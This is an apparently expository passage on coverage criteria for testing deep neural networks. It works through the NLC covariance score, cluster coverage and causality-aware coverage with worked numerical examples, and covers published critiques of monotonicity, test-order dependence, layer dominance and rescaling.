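NLC starts with the variance of a single neuron. If $o_n$ is the output of neuron $n$, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the test suite and $\mu_n$ is the neuron's mean output,

$$\sigma_n^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(o_n-\mu_n)^2\big].$$

The variance of a neuron's outputs is their average squared distance from the mean, so it grows as the outputs spread out. It needs no threshold, and every input affects it.

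For two neurons, NLC also uses their covariance,

$$\varsigma_{n_1,n_2}=\mathbb{E}\big[(o_{n_1}-\mu_{n_1})(o_{n_2}-\mu_{n_2})\big].$$

The covariance of two neurons is positive when they tend to be above their means on the same inputs, negative when one tends to be above its mean while the other is below, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For a layer of $m$ neurons, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is $m \times m$, with the variances on its diagonal and each covariance appearing twice, once on each side of the diagonal.

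The layer's score is the mean absolute value of the entries, and the network's score is the sum over its layers:

$$\mathrm{NLC}_l=\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\varsigma_{n_i,n_j}|,\qquad \mathrm{NLC}=\sum_l \mathrm{NLC}_l.$$

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, A and B, and that four inputs produce the outputs (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Neuron A has a mean of 1 and deviates from it by −1, 1, −1 and 1, so its variance is 1. Neuron B's variance is also 1. The products of their deviations are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0. The matrix is therefore

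$$\Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and the layer's score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

If the outputs are instead (0, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 2), the variances are unchanged but the covariance is 1, so the score is 4/4 = 1. These are the two suites from the A − B example with every output lowered by 1, which doesn't affect the covariance. NLC distinguishes the two suites, as its designers intended, but gives the higher score to the one with only two distinct outputs.

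The absolute values matter because covariances can be negative. For example, if two inputs produce the layer outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), each neuron has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −1. The raw entries of the covariance matrix would then sum to 0, even though the two outputs are quite different.

Dividing by $m_l^2$ stops a layer from scoring higher merely because its matrix is larger, but it also makes correlations matter more in wide layers. If 100 neurons each have a variance of 1 and all their covariances are 0, the score is 100/10,000 = 0.01. If the neurons vary together so that every covariance is 1, the score is 1. Doubling every activation in a layer quadruples its contribution, so one layer with large outputs can dominate the sum, as Kim and colleagues point out.

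### Updating the matrix as tests arrive

To update the score, a program needs to store only the number of inputs so far, their mean activation vector and their covariance matrix. It can then discard the individual activations. Suppose that $N$ earlier inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a new batch of $n$ inputs has mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$. The covariance of all the inputs together is

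$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}=\frac{N\Sigma+n\Sigma'}{N+n}+\frac{Nn}{(N+n)^2}(\mu-\mu')(\mu-\mu')^{\mathsf T}.$$

The first term is a weighted average of the two matrices. The second accounts for the distance between the two means. In the example, let the first batch be (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the second (0, 2) and (2, 2). Neuron B is constant within each batch, so the first term gives it a variance of 0. Its mean is 0 in one batch and 2 in the other, so the second term adds (4/16) × 2² = 1, which is the correct variance for all four inputs.

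The score can fall when a new input lands near the middle of the cloud. A fifth input at (1, 1) would reduce both variances from 1 to 0.8 and the layer's score from 0.5 to 0.4. Yuan and colleagues avoid this with an increase-only rule, which ignores any input that would not raise the score.

The rule affects even the four original inputs. If they arrive one at a time in the order listed, this is what happens:

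| Inputs so far | Variances | Covariance | Layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and (2, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| and (0, 2) | 0.89, 0.89 | −0.44 | 0.67 |
| and (2, 2) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The fourth input would lower the score, so the rule discards it and the suite's score stays at 0.67. Processing all four inputs as one batch gives 0.5. Kim and colleagues object to the rule because the result can depend on test order.

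Ren and colleagues use the name NLC+ for a version that adds an input only when it increases the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it gives more weight to large entries than the mean absolute value does. In the four-input example, the norm rises from 1.405 after the third input to 1.414 after the fourth, so NLC+ would keep the input that a rule based on the mean absolute value rejects. Two programs described as computing NLC with an increase-only rule can therefore keep different tests.

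#### Starting from the training data

NLC can initialize its count, mean and covariance from the training data. Without this step, the score measures the test suite's own spread, whereas with it the quantity of interest is how much the tests add to the spread of the training data.

For a layer with a single neuron, the update formula shows that a new input raises the variance exactly when the neuron's output is more than $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/N}$ from the mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs on the previous $N$ inputs. When the training set is large, this threshold is effectively one standard deviation. If the neuron's outputs follow a bell curve, about a third of ordinary inputs exceed it. The increase-only rule therefore counts less extreme outputs than SNAC does, since SNAC counts only outputs above the highest in the training data. The increases are tiny, though, because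 100 test images added to 50,000 training images make up only 0.2% of the data behind the matrix.

Mahalanobis surprise scores also use a covariance matrix, but they compute it once from the training data and use it to measure how far each test input lies from those data. NLC updates its matrix as tests arrive and scores the matrix itself.

#### One matrix per class

In a classifier, much of the spread in a late layer comes from the differences between classes. Suppose two images of a cat give a neuron outputs of 0 and 2, and two images of a dog give it outputs of 10 and 12. The variance is 1 within each class but 26 across all four images. The gap between the class means accounts for the other 25. A test suite could therefore get most of this variance from one typical cat image and one typical dog image.

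The class-conditional variant of NLC keeps a separate matrix for each class, so differences between cats and dogs cannot mask a lack of variety among the cats. A missing class is also obvious because its matrix stays empty. The variant works only for networks whose inputs belong to classes, and it multiplies the memory required by the number of classes. It also loses a useful property of the pooled score, which increases when a suite includes more than one class.

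### Memory and time

NLC's memory use and computation grow with the square of the layer's width. According to Ren and colleagues' analysis, it needs memory for $\sum_l m_l^2$ numbers and, for each test input, roughly $\sum_l m_l(m_l+1)/2$ multiplications, since the matrix is symmetric and only half of it needs computing. NC stores one true-or-false value per neuron and makes one comparison per neuron for each input.

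For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the covariance matrix has about 16.8 million entries, or 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Thirty-two such layers need about 2 gigabytes, which is thousands of times as much as NC needs but still fits on an ordinary GPU. The update is quadratic in the number of neurons, but it adds only about 8.4 million multiplications per input, half of the 16.8 million that a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs already performs. Ren and colleagues count NLC among the criteria that need little enough computation for use with language models. In their analysis, the increase-only version needs slightly less computation, though of the same order.

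#### Neurons in a convolutional layer

The formula for NLC assumes a list of neurons, but it isn't obvious what counts as a neuron in the convolutional layers of an image classifier. Such a layer slides many small sets of weights across the image, and each set produces a channel, which is a grid with one output for each position. If each position in each channel counts as a neuron, a layer with 64 channels of 224 × 224 positions has 3.2 million neurons, and its covariance matrix would take up about 41 terabytes.

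Some reduction is therefore necessary. One convention, used in the MindSpore testing toolkit's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics* to compute NC and related criteria, is to average each channel over all its positions before comparing it with the threshold, so 64 channels become 64 neurons. Under NLC, the same averaging would shrink the matrix to 4,096 entries.

Averaging a channel's outputs discards where in the image the channel responded. A channel with outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 in four positions has the same average as one with 1, 1, 1 and 1, although the first might be responding to an edge in one corner and the second faintly to the background. Taking the maximum would distinguish them but ignore everything except the strongest position. NLC has no threshold to set, but its users still have to decide how to summarise a channel, which layers to include, whether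 to start from training data and how many inputs to process at once.

### Counting clusters

Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, also treat the activations as a vector, but they check whether a new vector is far from the earlier ones. They wanted a coverage check for a fuzzer, which has to decide many times a second whether to keep a mutated input. The check should be fast, work on many kinds of network without special engineering, and be hard to exhaust, and reaching new coverage should help the fuzzer make further progress. They rejected neuron coverage partly because it is easy to satisfy, citing a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 randomly selected MNIST test images bring a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage.

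Odena and Goodfellow find the earlier activation vector nearest to the new one and measure the straight-line distance between them. If the distance exceeds a chosen value $L$, the new input counts as new coverage. Cluster coverage is the number of such inputs, each of which can be thought of as starting a new cluster. The threshold is needed because activations are continuous and almost never repeat exactly. If every new vector counted as new coverage, nearly every input would qualify and the fuzzer would get no guidance.

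Searching every earlier vector would get slower as the fuzzer ran, so they use an algorithm that finds an approximately nearest neighbour. They suggest that a yes-or-no check for any neighbour within range could be faster still, though it would sometimes miss new coverage. They also don't always compare all the activations, and often got good results from only the logits or only the layer before them. The logits are the raw scores for each label before the network converts them into probabilities, so a digit classifier has just ten.

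Cluster coverage and NLC each capture properties of a test suite that the other does not. The table below gives both scores, along with NC at a threshold of 0, for some small suites on a layer of two neurons, with $L$ = 1.5. The NLC column gives the score for the whole suite in one batch, without the increase-only rule.

| Outputs of A and B | NC | NLC | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) | 100% | 0.5 | 4 |
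| (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2), (1, 1) | 100% | 0.4 | 4 |
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 2) | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (10, 10) | 100% | 18.75 | 2 |

NC is not useful here. NLC gives by far the highest score to the last suite, in which three inputs are identical and one is far away, because squaring makes distant points count heavily. Cluster coverage gives that suite the same score as the third one, since an input just beyond $L$ and an input 100 times as far away each start one cluster. It gives its highest scores to the first two suites, whose inputs occupy four separate places. This ordering seems more sensible for a tester who wants many kinds of behaviour, while a tester looking for extreme activations would prefer NLC's.

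However, the answer depends on $L$. At $L$ = 3, the first suite has one cluster, because no two of its points are that far apart, while the last still has two. Odena and Goodfellow leave the choice of layer to experiment, and $L$ must also be chosen that way, because a distance that is large among logits may be small among thousands of activations. Having to choose $L$ conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' preference for criteria without hyperparameters.

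Another difference is that an extra test can never reduce the number of clusters, though the number can depend on the order of the tests. With $L$ = 1.5, the inputs (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 1) produce two clusters in that order. If (1, 1) comes first, they produce one, because the other two are each about 1.41 away from it.

Cluster coverage also does not depend on density once a cluster exists. A thousand more inputs near (0, 0) would leave it unchanged but would shrink the covariance matrix. If the network discards a difference between inputs before its last layer, cluster coverage computed only from the logits cannot reflect that difference. NLC sums over every layer, so the difference would affect it, though perhaps only slightly.

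### Recovering connections between neurons

NLC and cluster coverage both describe the positions of activation vectors, but neither measures whether one neuron affects another. Covariance within a layer cannot show such an effect, because neurons in the same layer of a simple network do not feed into each other. They vary together because they receive the same inputs.

An earlier criterion, sign-sign coverage, looked directly for influence between adjacent layers. To cover a neuron $a$ and a neuron $b$ in the next layer, a suite needs two inputs between which $a$ and $b$ both change sign while every other neuron in $a$'s layer keeps its sign. This isolates the effect of $a$ much as a controlled experiment would. But two natural images will rarely differ in the sign of just one neuron out of hundreds. The method also requires comparing pairs of inputs, and a suite of 10,000 inputs has about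 50 million pairs.

In 2023, Ji, Ma and colleagues, including Yuan and Wang, two of NLC's designers, proposed a statistical alternative in *CC* called causality-aware coverage. In the project's code repository, ZhenlanJi's *DL_CC*, they argue that existing criteria do not represent how one neuron influences subsequent ones. Their criterion scores a test suite by how many of these relationships its activations reveal.

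Ren and colleagues describe the procedure in most detail. The network's architecture supplies a list of possible causal relationships, since each connection from a neuron to one in the next layer is a route by which the first can affect the second. The program runs the test suite and tries to recover each connection from the activations alone. If $E$ is the set of connections in the architecture and $\hat{E}$ the set recovered from the suite, the coverage is

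$$\frac{|E\cap\hat{E}|}{|E|}.$$

In theory, two neurons are connected if no set of other neurons makes them independent. Two neurons are independent given a set of others if, once the values of those others are known, the first neuron's value does not help predict the second's. Checking every possible set would be impossible, as even 100 other neurons form more than $10^{30}$ sets.

#### The independence test

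A connection from $x$ to $y$ is hard to recover because of confounders, which are other neurons that feed into $y$ and vary with $x$. If $v_1$ strongly affects $y$ and usually rises when $x$ does, $y$ will rise with $x$ even if the weight between $x$ and $y$ is 0. Causality-aware coverage reduces this problem in four steps.

1. For each other neuron $v_i$ that feeds into $y$, compute its share of the total covariance with $x$, $\alpha_i=|\mathrm{cov}(v_i,x)|/\sum_j|\mathrm{cov}(v_j,x)|$.
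2. Shrink the neuron's output in proportion to that share, $v_i'=(1-\alpha_i)v_i$.
3. Recompute $y$ from $x$ and the shrunken outputs, which gives $y'$.
4. Test statistically whether $x$ and $y'$ are independent. If the test rejects independence, the suite has recovered the connection.

Suppose that two confounders have covariances of 0.9 and 0.1 with $x$, that both have weight 1, and that $x$ has weight 0. Ignoring the ReLU, $y$ has a covariance of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 with $x$, all of it spurious. The procedure multiplies the first confounder by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, which reduces the covariance to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A test with enough data could still detect this remaining covariance and count a connection of weight 0 as recovered.

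The correction gets weaker in wide layers because the shares add up to 1. If 1,000 neurons all have the same covariance with $x$, each has a share of 0.001 and the procedure keeps 99.9% of its activation. $y'$ is then almost identical to $y$, so the test mostly detects ordinary correlation between adjacent layers. Real layers fall somewhere between this case and one where a few neurons account for most of the covariance with $x$, which is where the correction works best.

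The recomputation in the third step can also count a connection that the suite never exercised. In the A − B example, A and B were equal on every input in the first suite, so the next neuron always output 0. If $x$ is A, its only confounder is B, with a share of 1, so the procedure sets B to 0. The recomputed neuron outputs 1, 1, 3 and 3, which depend on A, so the connection counts as recovered. A does affect the neuron when B is held fixed, but the suite never varied A on its own, so coverage would mislead a tester who reads it as a record of exercised behaviour.

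#### What it adds, and at what price

Unlike NLC and cluster coverage, causality-aware coverage is a percentage. Its maximum may be unreachable, because connections with weights close to 0 are almost undetectable. The criterion can only recover a connection if $x$ varies, so it recovers none from a neuron that outputs 0 for the whole suite, and none at all from a suite with only one test. Like any statistical test, it also detects weaker relationships when it has more data. Larger suites should therefore score higher even if their inputs are no more interesting, so experiments with this criterion need to control for suite size, as experiments with neuron counting do.

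This criterion misses some of what the other two detect. Once a suite has enough varied inputs to recover a connection, an input far from all the others adds nothing for that connection, though it could raise NLC sharply and start a new cluster.

The procedure needs covariance matrices like those of NLC, and a recomputation and a test for every connection. Two adjacent fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons have 16.8 million connections between them. Ji's team reduce the computation by using only some layers, and Ren and colleagues report that the team found three to be enough. Ji's team describe the computational overhead as moderate and say that the criterion outperforms earlier ones on varied natural inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden trigger that makes a tampered network give the attacker's chosen answer.

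## Mathematical analysis of the covariance score

Yuan and colleagues' eight requirements concern what a criterion should describe and how efficiently it can be computed. Kim and colleagues argue that the list omits the properties that make ordinary coverage usable: adding a test should not lower coverage (monotonicity), the order of the tests should not affect it (order independence), and it should have a known maximum. They also argue that the mean absolute entry discards much of the information in a covariance matrix, and that summing over layers lets one layer dominate the total.

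Most of this follows from the formula for NLC, so it doesn't depend on the dataset or network. How much it matters depends on what a tester uses the score for.

### Adding tests can lower the score

A criterion $f$ is monotone if $f(X)\le f(Y)$ whenever suite $Y$ contains every test in suite $X$. Statement coverage is monotone because a new test cannot undo the execution of a line. Kim and colleagues show that variance is not monotone with the example of a neuron that outputs +10 for one input and −10 for another. The outputs have mean 0 and variance 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 leaves the mean at 0 but lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite may still be the better one if the new inputs are interesting boundary cases.

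Inputs near the middle are not the only ones that lower the score. With two inputs so far, the distance from the mean that a new one must exceed to raise the variance, $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/N}$, is 10 × √1.5 ≈ 12.2. Repeating the input at +10 therefore lowers the variance from 100 to 88.9, although no input in the suite is more extreme. (Ren and colleagues print this condition with $n/(n+1)$ where the algebra gives $(n+1)/n$. Their version puts the threshold at 8.2 and so predicts that an input at +9 would raise the variance, when in fact it lowers it to 84.7.)

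The score can also fall when tests are added to real test sets. Ren's team computed NLC without the increase-only rule for sets of texts on three language models, then added an equal number of adversarial examples. The score fell by 2% to 18% in all 13 combinations of model, task type and attack. Copying a whole test set would leave its covariance matrix unchanged, so the fall must come from some difference between the adversarial examples and the originals. Perhaps misclassified texts tend to land between the classes, where they add little spread.

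A small random suite can score higher than a large one from the same source. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Every true covariance between different neurons is 0, so the layer's score should be 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. But a covariance computed from $n$ inputs is almost never 0, and here its absolute value averages about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$. The score is therefore about 0.081 with 100 inputs and about 0.009 with 10,000. The effect is smaller for real neurons because they are correlated, but a fair comparison of NLC scores still needs suites of equal size. The same is true of neuron-count scores, although their bias favours the larger suite.

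Without the increase-only rule, NLC can fall when tests are added and rise when tests are deleted. This is a serious defect for a development team that reruns a growing test suite before each release, but it doesn't affect someone comparing two finished suites of equal size. Averages generally behave this way (the average height of a class falls when a short pupil joins), and NLC without the rule is best read as an average. It measures how spread out a suite is rather than how much the suite has exercised.

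### Test order

Kim and colleagues illustrate their objection to the increase-only rule with the same four inputs, added in pairs. If the pair at ±5 comes first, the variance is 25, and the pair at ±10 then raises it to 62.5. If the pair at ±10 comes first, the variance is 100 and the rule discards the pair at ±5. The same suite therefore scores 62.5 or 100, depending on the order.

Running the tests one at a time produces a third possible score:

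| Order of outputs | Score after each test | Tests kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, 5, −5 | 0, 100, 100, 100 | 2 |
| 10, 5, −10, −5 | 0, 6.25, 72.2, 72.2 | 3 |
| 5, −5, 10, −10 | 0, 25, 38.9, 62.5 | 4 |

Of the 24 possible orders, four end with a score of 100, twelve with 72.2 and eight with 62.5. The score is highest when the rule has discarded half of the suite.

The rule restores monotonicity only when tests are appended to the end of a sequence. A larger suite in a different order can still score less than a smaller one. The inputs at ±10 score 100 alone, while the full suite scores less than 100 in 20 of its 24 orders. Ren and colleagues also computed NLC+, which has an increase-only rule, and found that adding adversarial examples lowered it in four of the 13 cases. That should be impossible if the program ran the original texts first and in the same order each time. Either the order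 or the sample changed between runs, or the score they report is not the Frobenius norm that the rule prevents from falling.

To measure the effect on real networks, Kim and colleagues computed NLC on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for three image classifiers. They ran the images in their original order and then in 20 random orders. The gap in this table is the difference between the highest and lowest of the 20 scores, as a percentage of the highest.

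| Dataset | Network | Standard deviation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.0068 | 1.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.0304 | 4.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet V2 | 0.0044 | 0.84% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.0681 | 7.46% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.1266 | 10.42% |
| ImageNet | MobileNet V2 | 0.1284 | 8.74% |

The gap is the difference between the two most extreme runs, so it would probably grow with more shuffles, and it overstates the typical error. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is between 0.3% and 1.1% of the average score. On ImageNet it is probably 2% to 3%, because the highest and lowest of 20 values from a normal distribution are usually a little under four standard deviations apart. A 20% difference between two suites on ImageNet would therefore be far too large to attribute to test order, but test order alone might explain a 3% difference.

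Kim and colleagues call this non-determinism, which is a bit strong, since repeated runs in the original order always gave the same score. But the order of image files is usually arbitrary, so two teams that store the same images under different names could report different coverage for the same suite. Coverage of ordinary software can also vary between runs when some tests are flaky, meaning their behavior can change from run to run. NLC, by contrast, varies with the order even though each image always produces the same activations.

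Testers could remove the dependence on order by defining a suite's score as the highest that any subset of its tests achieves. This score is monotone because adding tests never removes a subset. For a single neuron whose outputs run from $a$ to $b$, the variance cannot exceed $(b-a)^2/4$, and a subset with just the lowest and highest outputs reaches that value. The new score would therefore depend only on the neuron's range, regardless of where the other tests fell or how many there were, and would lose the sensitivity to density that Yuan and colleagues wanted.

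### No maximum

NLC is a sum of absolute values, and the formula puts no limit on their size. Yuan and colleagues anticipated objections to this and, according to Kim and colleagues, answered that a network's coverage is not directly comparable to that of ordinary software and that developers should simply try to raise NLC as high as they can.

That advice is workable for a fuzzer, which only has to compare one input's score with another's. Kim and colleagues agree that, apart from the problem with monotonicity, NLC could guide a test generator or help researchers compare test suites. They object that it gives developers no indication of when to stop testing. They see NLC as closer to what Kaufman and colleagues call mutation analysis, which researchers use to compare suites, than to mutation testing, which developers use to improve their own tests.

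The lack of a maximum also rules out comparing NLC with other criteria by subsumption, a classical method. One criterion subsumes another if every suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but no suite ever satisfies NLC. The practical loss is small, because Kim and colleagues expect most pairs of network criteria to be incomparable anyway, and even where one criterion subsumes another, no theory guarantees that the subsuming criterion finds more faults.

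NLC usually has a maximum for a given network, but its value is unknown. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so each neuron's output does too. For example, if pixels lie between 0 and 1, a first-layer ReLU neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2 outputs between 0 and 0.7, so its variance cannot exceed 0.7²/4 = 0.1225. The same argument limits every other neuron, and therefore the whole sum. But the exact range of a neuron deep inside a large network is very hard to compute, and a neuron reaches its maximum variance only if half the test inputs produce each extreme output, which would be a poor point at which to stop testing.

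Without the increase-only rule, a tester who instead stops when the score levels off would stop too soon. The variance of a random sample of $n$ inputs is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, so after 100 random images a neuron's variance averages 99% of its final value. By this standard, a suite of 100 images would be nearly as complete as one of 100,000.

Surprise scores, like NLC, have no maximum, so surprise coverage divides a limited range of them into sections. The same could work for NLC, but it would bring back settings that testers have to choose, and Chen and colleagues found that surprise coverage results can reverse when the upper limit of that range changes.

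A maximum isn't much of an advantage if suites reach it immediately, as they do for NC at a threshold of 0, or can never reach it, as with NBC for ReLU neurons. Kim and colleagues accept that 100% is impractical even for ordinary programs, because some requirements cannot be satisfied and others aren't worth the effort. The more useful feature of statement coverage, which NLC lacks, is its list of statements that have not run. A developer who reads that lines 40 to 50 never ran knows what kind of test to write, but can't tell this from an NLC of 3.2.

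### What the mean absolute entry loses

A covariance matrix describes the size and shape of a cloud of activations. The cloud has perpendicular axes, a longest one, a next longest and so on, and the matrix's eigenvalues are the variances along them. Kim and colleagues argue that NLC loses the shape, and give two matrices for a layer of three neurons:

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{bmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{bmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{bmatrix}.$$

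In $\Sigma_1$, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In $\Sigma_2$, the first and third neurons vary together more strongly than either pair in $\Sigma_1$, and the second is uncorrelated with both. The eigenvalues are 5.41, 4 and 2.59 for $\Sigma_1$ and 6, 4 and 2 for $\Sigma_2$. The absolute entries of each matrix add up to 16, so both layers score 16/9 ≈ 1.78.

This example proves less than it seems to, because any single number computed from a matrix will be the same for some pairs of different matrices. Losing information would be a fault if a tester had reason to prefer one of the two suites, but here it isn't clear which one a tester would prefer.

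A better objection is that NLC can give the worse suite a higher score. In the earlier example, the suite at (0, 0) and (2, 2) scored twice as much as the one that reaches all four corners. The problem is general because the absolute covariance of two neurons cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches that limit when one neuron's output is a linear function of the other's. For given variances, the score is therefore highest when all the points lie on a single line. Yuan and colleagues wanted a criterion that captures correlations between neurons. NLC does capture them, but it gives a suite a higher score when neurons are correlated, even though correlated neurons take on fewer distinct combinations of values.

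In some layers, neurons that fire together may often be detecting one feature jointly, so a suite that makes many of them rise and fall together may have exercised that feature. But it is hard to see why the score should reward this more than exercising two features separately.

Kim and colleagues also object that NLC counts each covariance twice, but this makes little difference in practice. In a layer of 100 neurons, 9,900 of the 10,000 entries (99%) are covariances. Counting each pair once would leave 4,950 covariances and 100 variances, so covariances would still make up 98% of the entries.

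NLC also fails on an example that its designers used against neuron counting, the 90-degree rotation of the points for the digit 7. In a two-neuron layer, that rotation turns each point $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, which swaps the two variances and changes the sign of the covariance. Because NLC takes absolute values, its score for the 7s stays the same. The score could change in a suite that contains other digits, because the program adds the covariances of all the digits before taking absolute values. But the class-conditional variant keeps a separate matrix for the 7s, so the rotation would never change its score.

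#### Density

Yuan and colleagues' fourth requirement is that a criterion take the density of the activations into account. Variance does this only roughly. Consider three suites of eight inputs on a single neuron:

| Outputs | Variance |
|---|---|
| −1 four times, 1 four times | 1 |
| −2, 0 six times, 2 | 1 |
| −1.5, −1, −0.8, −0.27, 0.27, 0.8, 1, 1.5 | about 1 |

The first suite has two dense spots and nothing between them. The second has one dense spot and two isolated points, the kind of rare behaviour the requirement was meant to pick out. The third is spread fairly evenly. NLC gives all three the same score, whereas cluster coverage with a distance of 1.5 would find three clusters in the second suite and only two in the first.

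A mean and a covariance matrix fully determine the density if the activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Yuan and colleagues' plots of their two-neuron classifier show a separate region for each digit, which is a good reason to doubt that the activations are Gaussian. One covariance matrix per class would help with the separation between digits, but not with irregular shapes within a digit's region.

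### One layer can decide the total

Kim and colleagues measured each layer's contribution to NLC and found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total for every network and dataset they tried. They conclude that NLC is not truly a layer-wise criterion.

Modest differences in output scale can produce such an imbalance. If nine layers each score 1 and a tenth has the same pattern of activations with outputs nine times as large, the tenth scores 9² = 81 and makes up 90% of the sum.

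One defence is that the last layers encode the most abstract features, and that researchers who have to pick a single layer often pick the deepest. Kim and colleagues reply that Yuan's team meant the score to include information from all the layers. A tester who wants only the last layer can score it directly and save the memory that the other covariance matrices take up.

The 89% figure describes the total score, but testers care about differences between suites. If two suites both score 9 on the last layer but score 1.0 and 1.5 on the earlier layers, the earlier layers determine which suite ranks higher, despite their small share of the total. Kim and colleagues don't report how much each layer contributes to the difference between suites. If the scores of all layers tend to rise by similar percentages, the last layer will also account for most of the difference.

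#### Rescaling a layer

A further problem with the sum, which Kim and colleagues do not raise, follows from a property of ReLU. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Let one layer compute $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, and let the next begin by computing $Vh+d$. Now multiply $W$ and $b$ by $c$ and divide $V$ by $c$. The first layer outputs $ch$ instead of $h$, and the next computes

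$$\frac{V}{c}(ch)+d=Vh+d,$$

which is what it computed before. The network's answer to every possible input is unchanged. But the first layer's covariance matrix is now $c^2$ times as large, and so is its contribution to NLC.

This makes NLC scores from two networks incomparable, even if the networks behave identically, and it can reverse the ranking of two suites on one network. Suppose suite P scores 1 on the first layer and 3 on the second, and suite Q scores 2 and 1.

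| Version of the network | Suite P | Suite Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| First layer doubled, weights after it halved | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 + 1 = 9 |

P is better than Q on the original network but worse on the rescaled one, although both networks give the same answer to every input.

The counting criteria are sounder on this point. KMNC, NBC and SNAC take their boundaries from the training data, whose activations grow by the same factor, so their scores stay the same. TKNC and TKNP depend only on how the neurons within a layer rank by activation, which doesn't change. NC is unaffected at a threshold of 0, but not at 0.75.

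The derivation needs an activation function like ReLU, and it fails for functions that flatten out at high values. Even if nobody rescales a trained network's layers by hand, the weight of each layer in the total still depends on a scaling that has no effect on the network's behaviour. The same is nearly true of the last layer. Doubling all of its raw scores makes the network's probabilities more extreme but never changes the top label, yet it quadruples that layer's part of NLC, which supplies over 89% of the total.

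Dividing each neuron's outputs by their standard deviation on the training data would remove the problem, since the factor $c$ then cancels. Neurons that never vary on the training data would need separate treatment. Kim and colleagues write that a sum over layers needs appropriate normalisation, but they do not propose a particular one.

### Other ways to score the matrix

Kim and colleagues prefer the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. It grows with the volume of the cloud, so it measures how much of the layer's space the activations fill, and it is 0 when they all lie on one line. They also consider the trace, which is the sum of the variances, and the spectral norm, which is the largest eigenvalue. They propose these scores on mathematical grounds and tested none of them on a network. For the examples above, the scores are:

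| Example | NLC | Determinant | Trace | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, all four corners | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two neurons, two corners twice each | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $\Sigma_1$ (chain) | 1.78 | 56 | 12 | 5.41 |
| $\Sigma_2$ (pair) | 1.78 | 48 | 12 | 6 |

The trace takes the least memory, because a program stores only one variance per neuron instead of the whole matrix. But it doesn't depend on the covariances, so it doesn't distinguish either pair of examples. That is arguably still an improvement on NLC, which gives the two-corner suite a higher score. The spectral norm distinguishes both pairs but also scores the two-corner suite higher, because that suite's points spread further along a single axis. Only the determinant scores the four-corner suite higher.

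The determinant has a drawback that the toy examples hide. A covariance matrix computed from $n$ inputs can have at most $n-1$ eigenvalues above 0, so the determinant is 0 unless a suite has more inputs than the layer has neurons. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, every suite of up to 4,096 images scores 0, whether it consists of copies of one photograph or of 4,096 different ones. (Geometric diversity, which is also a determinant, fails in the opposite case, when there are more images than features.)

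Adding tests doesn't always make the determinant nonzero. It stays 0 if even one ReLU neuron in the layer outputs 0 for the whole suite. It is also 0 for any suite when a final layer computes raw scores for 1,000 labels from only 512 neurons, because 1,000 weighted sums of the same 512 numbers can vary in at most 512 independent directions.

Even a positive determinant weights every axis equally. Raising the variance along the shortest axis from 0.000001 to 0.001 multiplies the determinant by 1,000, and so does raising the variance along the longest axis from 1 to 1,000. In a layer with hundreds of directions with almost no variance, the score may depend mostly on small fluctuations that have little effect on the network's output.

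The determinant does solve one problem that Kim and colleagues don't mention, which is that rescaling a ReLU layer can change how test suites rank. Multiplying the outputs of a layer of $m$ neurons by $c$ multiplies the determinant by $c^{2m}$, which adds $2m\log c$ to its logarithm for every suite. If testers add up the logarithms of the layers' determinants, rescaling therefore changes all the scores equally and leaves the ranking the same. But the determinant does no better than NLC with the rotated 7s, since no rotation changes it.

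Kim and colleagues accept that the determinant would not fix NLC's basic problems. For a single neuron, the determinant is just the variance, so adding the inputs at ±5 to those at ±10 still lowers the score from 100 to 62.5. The determinant also has no maximum.

#### Reporting each layer separately

To address the imbalance between layers, Kim and colleagues suggest reporting one score per layer, much as coverage tools for ordinary software report each file, class and function. Developers could then focus on the layers whose activations they can interpret. Per-layer scores also handle rescaling, since multiplying a layer's outputs by $c$ multiplies every suite's score on that layer by the same $c^2$.

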